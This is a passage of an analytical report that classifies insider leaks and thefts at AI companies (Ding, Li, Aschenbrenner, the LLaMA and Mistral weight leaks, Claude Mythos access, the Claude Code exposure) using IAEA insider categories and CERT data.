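The dismissals therefore don't clear Li. As Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* explains, a candidate who volunteers a former employer's secrets exposes himself to a claim even if the new employer is safe from one. When Lin granted the temporary order against Li in 2025, the judge found that xAI was likely to succeed on its trade secret claim, according to Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*. But that finding was preliminary, and the case concerned copied files. Li denies wrongdoing,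 Reuters reported in June 2026, and OpenAI says it never acquired any of xAI's secrets.

Leaving the files aside, if Li knowingly described secret methods, he would be passive under the stealth test, because OpenAI's engineers had invited him to speak and he told them what he already knew. Under the further-act test, he would be active if OpenAI needed only to hear the methods.

The IAEA's definition requires a passive insider to inform another adversary. If the interviewers didn't know they were hearing secrets, they weren't adversaries, and on a strict reading Li would not be a passive insider. The further-act test works better here, since someone who completes a theft doesn't need an accomplice. The stealth test can count Li as a passive insider only if the definition no longer requires the listener to be an adversary. Dropping this requirement seems reasonable for AI companies, because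 what the interviewers understood doesn't change what Li did, but it goes beyond the IAEA's text.

### Ding, Rongshu and "knowledge"

Nobody has shown that OpenAI asked Li for anything secret. Yuan Ye, the chairman of the Beijing start-up Rongshu, came closer to asking Ding for secrets. In August 2022 he sent Ding a screenshot that mentioned Moma, Google's intranet, and asked whether he had heard of "this library at Google". In messages translated for the trial and published by The Wire China, Ding replied that he knew it completely. Yuan suggested that he tell Rongshu's software group about it the following Thursday morning. Ding thought it better to wait until he got back.

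Yuan then asked whether there were any confidentiality requirements. Ding answered that they covered the documents but not knowledge, once a person had left the job. Yuan may have been taking a sensible precaution, or he may have suspected that the information was off limits and wanted reassurance. It is unclear whether Ding ever gave the talk.

Even by his own rule, Ding was not yet free to speak. He had accepted Rongshu's offer in June but did not resign from Google for another 18 months, and until then his employment agreement clearly bound him.

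Trade secret law matches about half of the rule, since it lets people take their expertise with them. In *Hooked Media v. Apple*, a 2020 decision that Mondaq quotes, a California appeals court sided with Apple, the new employer. It reasoned that letting a company sue a former employee for "using his or her own knowledge to benefit a new employer" would amount to a retroactive ban on competing.

The law still protects a secret that someone has memorised. Ding distinguished documents from knowledge, but the legal distinction is between secrets and general skill. He could have told Rongshu's engineers how to approach connecting thousands of chips, which any experienced specialist might know. If he had recited the specifications of Google's chips, leaving the documents in California would have been no defence.

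Real conversations are rarely this easy to classify. An engineer who has watched a method fail will avoid it at the next company, whether or not he means to use what he learned. That knowledge is part of his experience, but it could also save a competitor months of work. xAI listed similar information among the secrets in Li's slides.

Ding gave FBI agents another interpretation in January 2024, telling them he thought "confidential" meant confidential from competitors. (The judge excluded the interview from the trial because the agents had not read Ding his rights.) Rongshu was working on data security and encryption in August 2022, so Ding may not have considered it a competitor. Still, both remarks suggest that he had thought about Google's rules and preferred a reading that suited his plans.

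If Ding had given the talk and discussed only general skills, he would have been a disloyal employee, but the talk would not have made him an insider adversary. If he had knowingly revealed secrets, he would have been passive under the stealth test, and he would have been colluding with Yuan if Yuan understood what he was getting. The result under the further-act test is unclear because building a supercomputer is an ordinary commercial project, which may or may not become a malicious act when the builders rely on stolen information.

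Ding is still an active insider in the case as a whole. He had uploaded nearly 600 documents by the end of July, and anyone who both passes on information and copies files counts as active.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner and disclosure without malice

Aschenbrenner was a researcher on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In April 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had fired him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information.

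Aschenbrenner gave his side that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. After removing a reference to a future computing cluster, he had sent it to three outside researchers for comments, which he described as normal practice at the company. When he asked what in it was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He didn't consider this secret, because OpenAI had publicly given his team a four-year horizon.

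He also connected his dismissal to a memo he had written criticising OpenAI's security and shared with members of its board. According to him, OpenAI said the memo was a major reason it fired him instead of warning him.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims, including those about its security. Her statement did not describe what he had leaked. No court has examined either account, so the evidence is weaker than in the cases of Li or Ding.

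If outside feedback was normal and the document held nothing sensitive, Aschenbrenner did nothing unauthorised and belongs in no category. The case is harder to classify if he knowingly broke a rule, because the IAEA's definition of an insider covers any intentional unauthorised act, whatever the motive. But to be a passive insider he would also have to supply information for a malicious act, and three researchers commenting on a safety plan are not obviously planning one.

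Motive doesn't determine whether someone is a passive insider. An engineer who gives a competitor a model's design because she believes knowledge should be free is still helping it take something that isn't hers to give. Aschenbrenner, by his account, wanted advice on a plan meant to help OpenAI. Sharing information for that purpose may breach a contract and perhaps justify dismissal, but it doesn't make someone a passive insider. Using the term for such cases would let a company describe a disagreement about its own rules as sabotage.

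His case also shows a flaw in the further-act test. Nobody had to commit a malicious act after he sent the document, so the test, applied mechanically, classifies him as an active insider who has completed a theft. It would need a separate check for malicious purpose to be used safely. The stealth test at least does not classify him as a thief.

The stealth test is also the better fix because companies use these categories to plan their defences, and secret uploads and conversations need different ones. Data loss prevention software may catch an upload, but a company can do little about a conversation except limit how much each person knows, as the IAEA recommends for collusion.

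### Why proven cases are scarce

Conversations leave few traces, so the lack of a proven passive insider is poor evidence that AI staff keep secrets well. A year and a half later, Google could still reconstruct Ding's uploads from its logs, but they could not show what he told Rongshu's software group, if he told it anything. xAI had Li's slides but did not know whether he had shown them to anyone.

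The people present when information is passed on often have good reasons to say nothing. Sarah Tishler, a lawyer at Beck Reed Riden, observed in October 2025 that anything Li said in the civil case could be used in the criminal one. Those who heard the information are no more likely to come forward if doing so would expose their employer to a lawsuit.

The victim also cannot easily detect the theft by examining the competitor's product. A company that loses its customer list may notice a rival calling its customers, but Mondaq notes that it is much harder to tell from outside whether a language model uses a particular stolen method. Spoken information is probably the hardest to trace, because the rival's engineers would write their own code from the description, leaving no copied text to find.

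Courts also protect the freedom to change jobs, and job changes give people most of their opportunities to pass on information. California voids agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. In many other places, a company can argue that a former employee will inevitably disclose its secrets in a sufficiently similar job. California's courts reject that argument, as in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), because it would have the same effect as the agreements the state voids. A company there has to show that somebody acquired, disclosed or used the secret. This probably lets some guilty people escape liability, but the alternative would put every experienced engineer who accepts a better offer under suspicion.

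A company that sues on suspicion also takes a financial risk. OpenAI has asked the court to make xAI pay $1,041,859.90 towards its legal costs, claiming that xAI brought the case in bad faith. Companies still filed a record 1,552 trade secret suits in federal courts in 2025, about 20% more than the year before, according to figures from the research firm Lex Machina that Mondaq cites. But a log of a large download makes for a far stronger case than a worrying conversation. Anyone who also copied files counts as an active insider, so the passive category contains only people who did nothing but talk, and they are the hardest to catch.

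A case against a passive insider would be easier to prove if the requests for information were in writing. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI over its recruitment of Apple's hardware staff. Apple alleges that Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer, used Apple's internal codenames to ask candidates "What's the plan" for unreleased products, and that he told them to bring "actual parts" to interviews for "show and tell".

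These allegations are untested, but they describe a knowing listener, which xAI's complaint did not. If they are true, a candidate still employed by Apple who knowingly revealed its secret plans in reply would be a passive insider under the stealth test. One who smuggled a circuit board out of the building for the interview would be active if he knew it was forbidden. One candidate reportedly said he "didn't even know we could take those from the office", so he at least may have believed it was allowed.

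## Leaks through outside recipients and by accident: LLaMA and the unwitting insider

Ding and Levandowski stole from their employer, and xAI says Li stole from it. The weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta offered to selected researchers in February 2023, may have leaked through someone Meta never employed. Within about a week, anyone could download them without Meta's permission. How to classify the leak depends on whether a person who only received a copy of a model counts as an insider, and whether carelessness alone can make someone an unwitting insider.

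### How LLaMA became public

LLaMA's largest version had 65 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI let people use their newest models only through an app or a programming interface, so the weights stayed on the companies' own computers. Meta let approved applicants download the weights and run the model themselves, which it said would help them study problems such as bias and misinformation. Meta would approve applicants case by case, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. Researchers, government officials and members of civil society could qualify, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

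On Friday 3 March, somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link led to a torrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from one another, so there was no central copy to remove. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* places the leak a week after Meta began receiving requests for access. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) dates the post to Thursday rather than Friday, and reports that the poster used the name "llamanon" and released the versions with 7 billion and 65 billion parameters. Vice called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

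Somebody then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's own LLaMA page on GitHub, the site where Meta published the model's code. Analytics India Magazine reported that the proposal also included the form people used to apply for access, apparently as a joke about the application process. A second proposal linked to an alternative set of weights. Those files may have come from a separate download, which would mean more than one copy had leaked, or they may have been the same files in another format.

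Meta said little in public. Boughedda reported that its spokesperson did not deny the leak and told Vice that the company's goal was to share advanced models with researchers who could help improve them. Several days later the torrent was still available, and Analytics India Magazine saw no sign that Meta had acted. Takedown notices could have removed links from websites but not the copies already on people's computers.

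In June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and the senior Republican of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They put "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta had protected the model so lightly that it "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". They added that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success, which seems to hint that Meta did not much mind the model spreading. Even if they were right and Meta expected the weights to spread, it had not given whoever posted them permission to do so.

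The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, what safeguards it had used to keep the weights from spreading, and whether it had sent any takedown notices. The first two answers would help classify the leak, because they would show how easily a stranger could have gotten approval.

### What anyone knows about the leaker

The press reports from March 2023 identify the leaker only as llamanon, and the senators' letter three months later names nobody. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had carelessly left in the files a unique identifier that Meta had added to trace leaks. If this unconfirmed claim is true, Meta could have worked out whose copy had leaked, but that person may not have been llamanon, because a researcher might have passed the files to a friend or had them stolen.

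Whoever posted the torrent meant to publish the weights, since they advertised the download link on 4chan. It is unclear whether Meta had approved that person to receive the weights. The person could have been a Meta employee, although no report suggests this, and a recipient's identifier in the files would make it less likely.

### Is an approved researcher an insider?

The IAEA defines an insider by authorised access, not employment, and access to sensitive information is enough. On that wording alone, a researcher approved for access to LLaMA is an insider. The IAEA's guidance can also apply when other organisations, such as the regulator, hold information about a facility. A researcher who keeps LLaMA on a university server is in much the same position as an official who keeps a plant's security plan in a government office.

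Most of the guidance is written for insiders who come to the operator's premises or log in to its network. A contractor at a nuclear plant passes through a gate, works alongside employees and can lose his badge at any time. The operator can film him, restrict which rooms he enters, inspect his work and require a second person to be present. Meta could do none of this to a researcher who had downloaded a full copy of LLaMA. It could check applicants beforehand and mark each copy to trace a leak afterwards, but it had almost no way of noticing what a recipient did in between.

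A closer nuclear comparison might be a plant that ships uranium to another plant, which has its own guards, inventory and insider risks. Meta sent its weights to recipients who may have had ordinary computer security but, as far as anyone has reported, had nothing designed to stop a colleague from copying the weights.

It still makes sense to count authorised recipients as insiders. They can do everything with the file that a dishonest employee could, and they don't have to get past any defences to obtain it. Calling them outsiders would suggest that firewalls and locked doors offer some protection against them. But a developer also gives up most of its ordinary measures against insiders when it hands over the weights.

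Some researchers respected Meta's restrictions. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary on the leak, a Stanford team that built a model called Alpaca from LLaMA withheld Alpaca's weights while it talked with Meta. This is weak evidence about recipients in general, since a named university team had far more to lose than an anonymous person on 4chan.

### Five ways the weights could have escaped

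The leak's category depends on how llamanon got the files. The table shows the category for each of five possibilities, none of which the public evidence rules out.

| What happened | Category |
|---|---|
| An approved researcher posted the weights deliberately | Active non-violent insider |
| Someone tricked an approved researcher and took a copy | The researcher was an unwitting insider, and the thief an external adversary |
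| An approved researcher left the weights where anyone could find them, and a stranger posted them | None for the researcher, who made a mistake; the stranger was an external adversary |
| A stranger obtained the weights by posing as a real researcher | External adversary |
| An applicant gave a real name but lied about the purpose, then posted the weights | Active non-violent insider |

A researcher who posted the weights deliberately would be an active rather than a passive insider under both tests. Uploading the files under a nickname is a stealthy way to move them, so it meets the stealth test. It also meets the further-act test, because the leak was complete once the files were online and nobody else had to break in.

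"Theft" is a slightly awkward word for this case, because the researcher had Meta's permission to have the files but not to share them publicly. "Abrupt" fits better, since a single upload released all the files.

Carelessness is harder to classify because it covers several kinds of behaviour. Suppose a researcher gave a copy to someone in the same laboratory who had never applied for access, expecting it to go no further, and that person posted it. The researcher knowingly broke Meta's conditions, which is an intentional unauthorised act, but had no part in the decision to publish. As with the colleague who scanned Ding's badge, "active" describes what the researcher did knowingly, and "unwitting" is the most that could describe the researcher's contribution to the leak.

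Whether someone who lied on an application had authorised access depends on what the lie was about. If a stranger posed as a real professor, Meta approved the professor, not the stranger, so the stranger was an external adversary. If an applicant used his own name but invented a research project, Meta mistakenly approved him, so his access was authorised even though he got it by deceit.

The IAEA might classify an impostor differently. It lists checks on identity and work history among its measures against insiders, which suggests that a nuclear plant would treat an impostor it had hired as an insider. That is sensible because the impostor would get a badge, colleagues and a supervisor, whereas a false applicant for LLaMA got only a download. The practical lesson for the developer is the same in both cases, because only the check before approval could have stopped either person.

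### The Mistral model and the customer's employee

A similar leak in January 2024 is easier to classify because the model's developer said who had leaked it. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, around 28 January. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users noticed that the model used the same prompt format as models from Mistral, a French AI company, and scored close to OpenAI's GPT-4 on one test. Some wondered whether Mistral had leaked it on purpose, since the company often released models with little announcement.

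Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, blamed the leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He said the files were an old model, which Mistral had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly. The leaked copy was quantised (compressed by storing its numbers less precisely) and watermarked. The Decoder, a site that covers AI, reported the same explanation and noted that the old model matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, in early tests.

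Mistral gave the model to a customer, which presumably gave the employee access. The employee was therefore an insider at the customer's company in the ordinary sense, but an insider to Mistral only if a recipient's authorisation extends to its staff. It should, because a company can use a model only through its employees, and Mistral must have expected some of them to handle the files.

If Mensch was right, the employee was an active non-violent insider, because "over-enthusiastic" describes only a motive. The main reason to doubt this classification is that Mensch also said Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly". If the customer was free to share it, the employee did nothing unauthorised and doesn't belong in any category. But Mensch called it a leak, which implies that there were limits on sharing it.

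The evidence is limited. Mensch did not name the employee or the customer, and no court has examined the claim. He also had an obvious reason to describe the model as old and the leak as harmless. Mistral may have used the watermark to identify which customer's copy had leaked, but he did not explain how the company traced it to an employee.

Mistral's response was unusually relaxed. Mensch apparently commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", and VentureBeat found the files still online when it published its report. This suggests Mistral did not think it had lost much. It doesn't show whether the employee had permission, since a company may decide that enforcing a rule isn't worth the trouble.

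### A contractor and Claude Mythos

Developers can avoid handing over weights by running a model on systems they control and letting outsiders use it remotely. The senators asked Meta whether it had considered this. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies remote access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of how well it could find weaknesses in software.

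On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced the programme. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that one of them was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one, and that the group relied partly on that person's access. They guessed where to find the model using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, the training-data company that Scale AI sued in 2025. The word "leaked" in the second title is misleading, because nothing suggests that the group obtained the model's weights.

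The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group used the contractor's credentials and reportedly gave the model only harmless tasks. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had found no sign that the intrusion went beyond them.

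If Bloomberg's account is right, the contractor was an active non-violent insider and the other members were external adversaries colluding with an insider. The IAEA expressly counts contractors as insiders, so this classification is less debatable than it is for LLaMA's researchers. It is unclear whether the contractor had permission to use Mythos, but the guessing suggests not. Any permission would not have extended to the rest of the group. The contractor would have been a passive insider if he or she had only described Anthropic's systems to people who then broke in by themselves, and an unwitting one if the others had used the credentials without the contractor's knowledge.

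This would be the clearest collusion between an insider and outsiders in any of the AI cases. But Bloomberg's account relies on one unnamed person and documents Bloomberg viewed, and Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating. The information from Mercor also makes it harder to separate insiders from outsiders, because the group seems to have obtained some of an insider's knowledge from a company that worked with Anthropic, not from anyone at Anthropic.

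David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such an incident "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access. His point about numbers is sound and also applies to LLaMA, but it does not quite explain this incident, because the reported route ran through a contractor rather than one of those companies. He also inferred that China must already have had the model, which was a guess.

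Anthropic was still better placed than Meta had been, because the group had only remote access to the model. Anthropic could in principle find the group's sessions in its records and cut them off, which Meta could not do, although the group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Withholding the weights limits how much an insider can keep, even if it may not prevent the insider from abusing access.

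### Phishing and the unwitting insider

No one in these leaks is known to have been an unwitting insider, meaning someone an adversary exploits without their knowledge. The obvious way for this to happen at an AI company is phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to get information or access.

OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes the best-documented attempt, by a suspected China-based hacking group. In May 2024, a source OpenAI considered credible warned the company that the group was emailing some of its employees. The attackers posed as ChatGPT users with a technical problem and attached a file called "some problems.zip". An employee who opened the contents would have seen a document listing plausible error messages while hidden software gave the attackers control of the computer, including the ability to take screenshots and copy data.

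An employee who fell for this would have matched the IAEA's example of an unwitting insider almost exactly. Helping a user with an error message is normal at a software company, and the document would have given the employee little reason to be suspicious. The attackers would have gained access to whatever that employee could reach, possibly including research documents or code.

But OpenAI said its security systems had blocked the emails, so by its account the attempt to create unwitting insiders failed. *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (Fiegerman, 2024), which reported the disclosure that October, correctly described it as an attempt. OpenAI says the attackers wrote to both personal and corporate addresses, but its description of what the security team found mentions only the corporate ones, and its filters would not normally cover employees' private email.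 Probably nobody opened the file, since OpenAI called the attempts failures and later wrote that the emails had not reached employees' inboxes, but this is the company's own account.

The same group had asked ChatGPT for variations on a job recruitment message. OpenAI doesn't say who the message was for, but it would be a sensible way to approach AI staff, who hear from recruiters so often that another message would hardly look strange. An engineer who opened a fake job offer would still be an unwitting insider, even if he was hoping to leave, because he wouldn't have intended to help a thief.

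"Unwitting" describes what the person knew at the time of the act. If an employee opens the attachment, realises an hour later what it was and says nothing for fear of trouble, opening it was still unwitting. None of the categories fits the silence well, because it is deliberate and may help the attackers, but the employee doesn't intend to help them. A company that punishes people for clicking will probably get more of this silence.

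### Publishing secrets by mistake

On 31 March 2026 a security researcher, Chaofan Shou, found that Anthropic had published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), the code was in version 2.1.88 of the package that users download from npm, a public software library. Anthropic had included a source map, a file that links the finished program to the original code so that developers can find faults. Shou announced this on X, and within hours people had saved copies of the code in several public places.

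Anthropic exposed about 500,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026). The files contained no model weights, but they did include the software that gives the model instructions for using other programs and restricts what it does. A competitor could learn from this software how to improve its own tool. Anthropic called the exposure "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach".

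If that is correct, whoever prepared the release was neither an unwitting insider nor an insider adversary. Shou found the file after Anthropic had published it, and the people who copied it came later. They took advantage of the mistake, but nobody is known to have manipulated the employee into making it. One way to separate the two situations is to ask whether an adversary used the person to cause the loss or only benefited afterward. If an attacker had secretly altered Anthropic's release software so that a routine update included the source code, the employee who approved the update would have been an unwitting insider.

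The same test applies to the researcher who left LLaMA's weights in an open folder. A stranger who found them would have exploited the folder, not the researcher. The distinction matters even when the result is the same, because the remedies differ. For example, teaching staff to recognise suspicious emails would not have kept a source map out of a software package.

Roy Paz, a security researcher at LayerX Security, told Nolan that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied this. If Paz was right, the employee may have knowingly broken a rule, but that alone would not make them an insider adversary, because someone who skips a check to save time does not intend to publish the company's code.

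Anthropic's record makes its explanation of "human error" more believable. An early version of Claude Code exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025. Days before the 2026 incident, outsiders had been able to read nearly 3,000 of Anthropic's internal files, including a draft announcement of Mythos. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) attributes this to a default setting that made uploaded files public. Three such exposures in 14 months look more like poor checking than sabotage. A company would still prefer to announce an error, and an employee could leak code deliberately by leaving a file in a release and calling it an oversight, but there is no evidence that this happened here.

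Paz compared a proper release process to "a vault requiring several keys to open". Nuclear operators use a similar safeguard, the two-person rule, to make it harder for a dishonest employee to act alone. At a software company, a second person required to inspect each package before release might have noticed the source map, whether it was included deliberately or by accident.

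## What the cases show about insider behaviour, and what they cannot show

Eleven people in the AI cases took confidential files, released a model or shared access to one without permission, or are accused of doing so. Eight were employees who joined another company or planned to start their own. The other three were probably not employees of the model's developer: whoever leaked LLaMA, the employee of Mistral's customer, and the contractor linked to the group that used Claude Mythos.

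The table omits people who fit no category, such as the employee who published Claude Code's source by mistake. It also omits the intern who scanned Linwei Ding's badge and the two former xAI employees who shared work chats, because they are doubtful examples of insider adversaries. The categories depend on the allegations being true.

| Person and access | Target and pace | First copying to discovery | What led to discovery | Recipient | Outcome | Category and proof |
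|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google engineer; access through his job | Documents on AI chips and data centres; protracted | 587 days | A tip from outside about his pitch | His own start-up, by intention; no known transfer | Just under a year in prison; both sides are appealing | Active non-violent; jury verdict |
| Anthony Levandowski, head of Google's lidar team; access through his job | About 14,000 design files and some documents; mostly abrupt | 6 to 9 months after the bulk download | Suspicion after he and others left | Himself and Uber, by intention | 18-month sentence, then a pardon | Active non-violent; guilty plea on one document |
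| Two other Waymo employees; access through their jobs | Files on suppliers and manufacturing; pace unclear | Probably a few months at most | The same investigation | Otto, Waymo believed | Waymo did not sue them | Active non-violent; complaint only |
| Xuechen Li, xAI engineer; access through his job | Source code; abrupt | 17 days | Routine review of transfer logs | OpenAI, according to xAI | Lost his job offer; suit and FBI inquiry open in February 2026 | Active non-violent; reported written admission |
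| Jimmy Fraiture, xAI engineer; access through his job | Source code and a recording; pace unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None known; he says he deleted the material | xAI did not sue him | Active non-violent, if he knew he lacked permission; complaint |
| Former Scale AI manager; access through his job | More than 100 documents; pace unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Mercor, according to Scale | Scale sued him | Active non-violent; complaint, though he admits having old files |
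| Palantir engineer; access through her job | Confidential documents; pace unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Herself, before joining Percepta | Palantir sued her | Active non-violent; complaint |
| LLaMA leaker, perhaps an approved researcher | Model weights; abrupt | None, since the leak was public | The leaker announced it | Anyone | No public identification | Active non-violent, if approved; press reports |
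| Employee of Mistral's customer; access through the customer | Weights of an older model; abrupt | Days | Users recognised the model | Anyone | No known penalty | Active non-violent; statement by Mistral's chief executive |
| Anthropic contractor; extent of access unclear | Use of Mythos, not its weights; repeated | Up to three weeks | A press report | A private online group | Anthropic was investigating | Active non-violent; one unnamed source and some documents |

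Only the Ding and Levandowski rows rest on convictions, and Ding's verdict is narrower than it looks. MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026) reports that, in his request for a new trial, Ding said the jury had found 97 of 112 alleged trade secrets unproved, which leaves 15. Prosecutors spoke of 105 secrets, so his total may include the seven categories as well. The jury still convicted him on every count, presumably because it found at least one secret proved in each category. His classification also stays the same, since he had no permission to copy the other documents.

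### Patterns among the eight employees

An older and larger group of cases gives some idea of whether the eight employees are unusual. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (2011) analyses 48 thefts prosecuted in American courts. Moore, Cappelli and colleagues did the analysis for CERT, a cybersecurity programme at Carnegie Mellon University that has collected insider cases since 2002.

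| Pattern | The eight AI employees | CERT's 48 cases |
|---|---|---|
| New job or start-up | All 8 moved or were planning to | 65% had already accepted a job or started a competing company |
| Authorised access to what they took | All 8, as far as anyone has shown | Almost three-quarters |
| Took something within a month of resigning | 5 of the 6 whose timing is known; the sixth did so "about a month" before | 56% |
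| Discovery without technical monitoring | 4 of the 5 whose discovery is known | Non-technical employees made 72% of the discoveries that CERT could trace to a person |
| Explicit deception of the employer | 2 (Ding, and Li if xAI is right) | 31% |
| Help from another insider in the theft | None shown | About 19% |

Job moves are the most consistent pattern, partly because of how the cases became public. Seven of the eight employees appear in lawsuits that a company filed after staff left for a competitor or a start-up. An employee who copied the same files and stayed, or who left to teach at a university, would have given the company less reason to sue. Ding started copying before he had accepted an offer, as did Li if OpenAI's dates are right, so an employer that waits for a resignation before looking at someone's downloads may be too late.

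Routine access is just as common among the eight, and no one accuses any of them of breaking into a system to get the files. But so many people can have access that it does little to identify who is dangerous. According to Bloomberg Government, Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied. Prosecutors said Google had restricted the secrets to staff whose duties related to them. Both statements could be true if the lawyers were talking mainly about documents that the jury did not find to be secrets. In that case, the restriction protected only a small part of what Ding took.

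Li's case is the only one in which a company's monitoring software led it to the main theft, and that happened only after he had left. Google needed a tip to find Ding's main theft, though its software did detect his last and smallest batch of files. Waymo looked for downloads only after it became suspicious of Otto.

There is less evidence on false statements, because it comes only from Ding and, if xAI is right, from Li. Two people are too few to show that insiders usually lie when questioned, especially as employers are known to have questioned so few insiders.

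None of the eight is known to have taken model weights. The weights that did leak, LLaMA's and Mistral's, seem to have leaked through outsiders the developers had given copies to. One possible reason is size. At two bytes per number, the largest LLaMA model takes up about 130 gigabytes, over 13 times as much as Levandowski's bulk download. Another is that a competitor can learn from documents and code while building its own model, but would have trouble explaining a copy of someone else's. The cases don't show that employees won't steal weights, because few of the eight are likely to have had access to a frontier model's weights. Levandowski worked on cars, and the Scale and Palantir cases concerned business documents and data software.

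### CERT's entitled independents and ambitious leaders

Moore and colleagues sorted their cases by how the thief carried out the theft, not by how much the thief took part in it. An "entitled independent" (27 cases) acts mostly alone and takes information to a new job or a side business. An "ambitious leader" (21 cases), who may be an insider or an outsider, recruits insiders to steal for some larger purpose.

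| | Entitled independent | Ambitious leader |
|---|---|---|
| Planned more than a month before leaving | 33% | 71% |
| Began stealing more than a month before leaving | 19% | 43% |
| Stole within a month of resigning | 52% | 62% |
| Deceived the employer explicitly | 22% | 43% |
| Showed signs of dissatisfaction with the job | 33% | 10% |

Li fits the entitled independent fairly well. He helped build Grok and allegedly copied its code three days before resigning. The alleged deletion of his logs is less typical, since most independents in CERT's cases did little to deceive anyone. Moore and colleagues thought this was because the independents didn't believe they were doing anything wrong. The Waymo hardware engineer who allegedly downloaded three files on the day he resigned fits the type better than Li does.

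Levandowski is closer to an ambitious leader. He spent months planning his company and talked to more than 20 colleagues about it. However, the type's defining feature is supposed to be recruiting others to steal, and nobody has shown that he got any of his colleagues to do so.

Ding is the hardest to classify. Moore and colleagues treated all 12 thefts meant to benefit a foreign government or company as ambitious leader cases, because they thought loyalty to another country works like a recruiter. That rule makes Ding an ambitious leader, and he did begin copying 19 months before he resigned. But he seems to have stolen alone, and the judge called the theft "disorganized", Law360 reported, so he doesn't seem like a leader with a plan. Without the rule about foreign companies, he would look more like an entitled independent who also wanted to be a chief executive.

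The two types overlap so much that this kind of trouble is to be expected. CERT's researchers looked for a single pattern in thefts of intellectual property and could not find one, according to their guide to insider threats, excerpted by InformIT. Their evidence of entitlement is also weak. They point out that 60% of the independents had helped develop the information they stole or had signed an agreement about who owned it. Helping to develop something might make a person feel entitled to it, but signing an agreement that the company owns it should have the opposite effect. They also conclude in their report that independents are more likely than leaders to steal from their own area of work, but their table gives 74% for independents and 86% for leaders.

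The finding on timing is more useful because it doesn't depend on the two types. More than half of the thieves CERT studied took something within a month of resigning, and so did most of the AI employees whose dates are known. This could easily become a rule that security staff should check the last 30 days of downloads whenever somebody resigns.

Such a check would probably have caught Li before his last day. It would have worked much less well on Ding and Levandowski, the two employees with convictions. Ding resigned on 26 December 2023, so a 30-day search would have found the 66 files he uploaded on 2 December, which Google already knew about. It would have found none of the documents that prosecutors called trade secrets, because he had uploaded the last of those nearly eight months before he resigned. For Levandowski, the search would have reached back to 28 December 2015 and missed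 his download of 14,000 files by 17 days. It would have found the tracking document he later admitted stealing, which he downloaded on 11 January, and that might have made someone look further. A 90-day search would have caught Levandowski's larger download. Finding Ding's first uploads would have required more than a year and a half of records.

CERT's figures don't contradict this. "Stole within a month of resigning" means the thief took at least some of the material that month, and 29% of the thieves had started more than a month before they left. The figures are also old, since CERT published them in 2011, when fewer employees had personal cloud accounts that could hold thousands of work documents.

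### Do insiders stop when they are likely to be identified?

The IAEA assumes that non-violent insiders stop when they are confronted. Among the eight employees, only Ding is known to have faced questions from his employer while he could still take more files. His conduct after the interview of 8 December 2023 is therefore the best test of the assumption, though it is only one case.

An insider may stop uploading files because he has given up the theft, in which case he ideally destroys or returns what he has. He may also stop because he is hurrying to get away with what he has already taken. A company watching its network cannot tell the two apart at first, so it has to see what he does next.

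Ding seems to have hurried after the interview. In the following weeks he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, tried to open more internal documents and, according to the Department of Justice, downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer.

It is less clear that the interview caused any of it. By 8 December Ding was already raising money for his company, so he might have booked the same flight without the interview. The interview may even have reassured him, since the investigator believed him. Moore and colleagues describe a general pattern in which a successful deception makes the insider less worried about getting caught, which encourages more theft.

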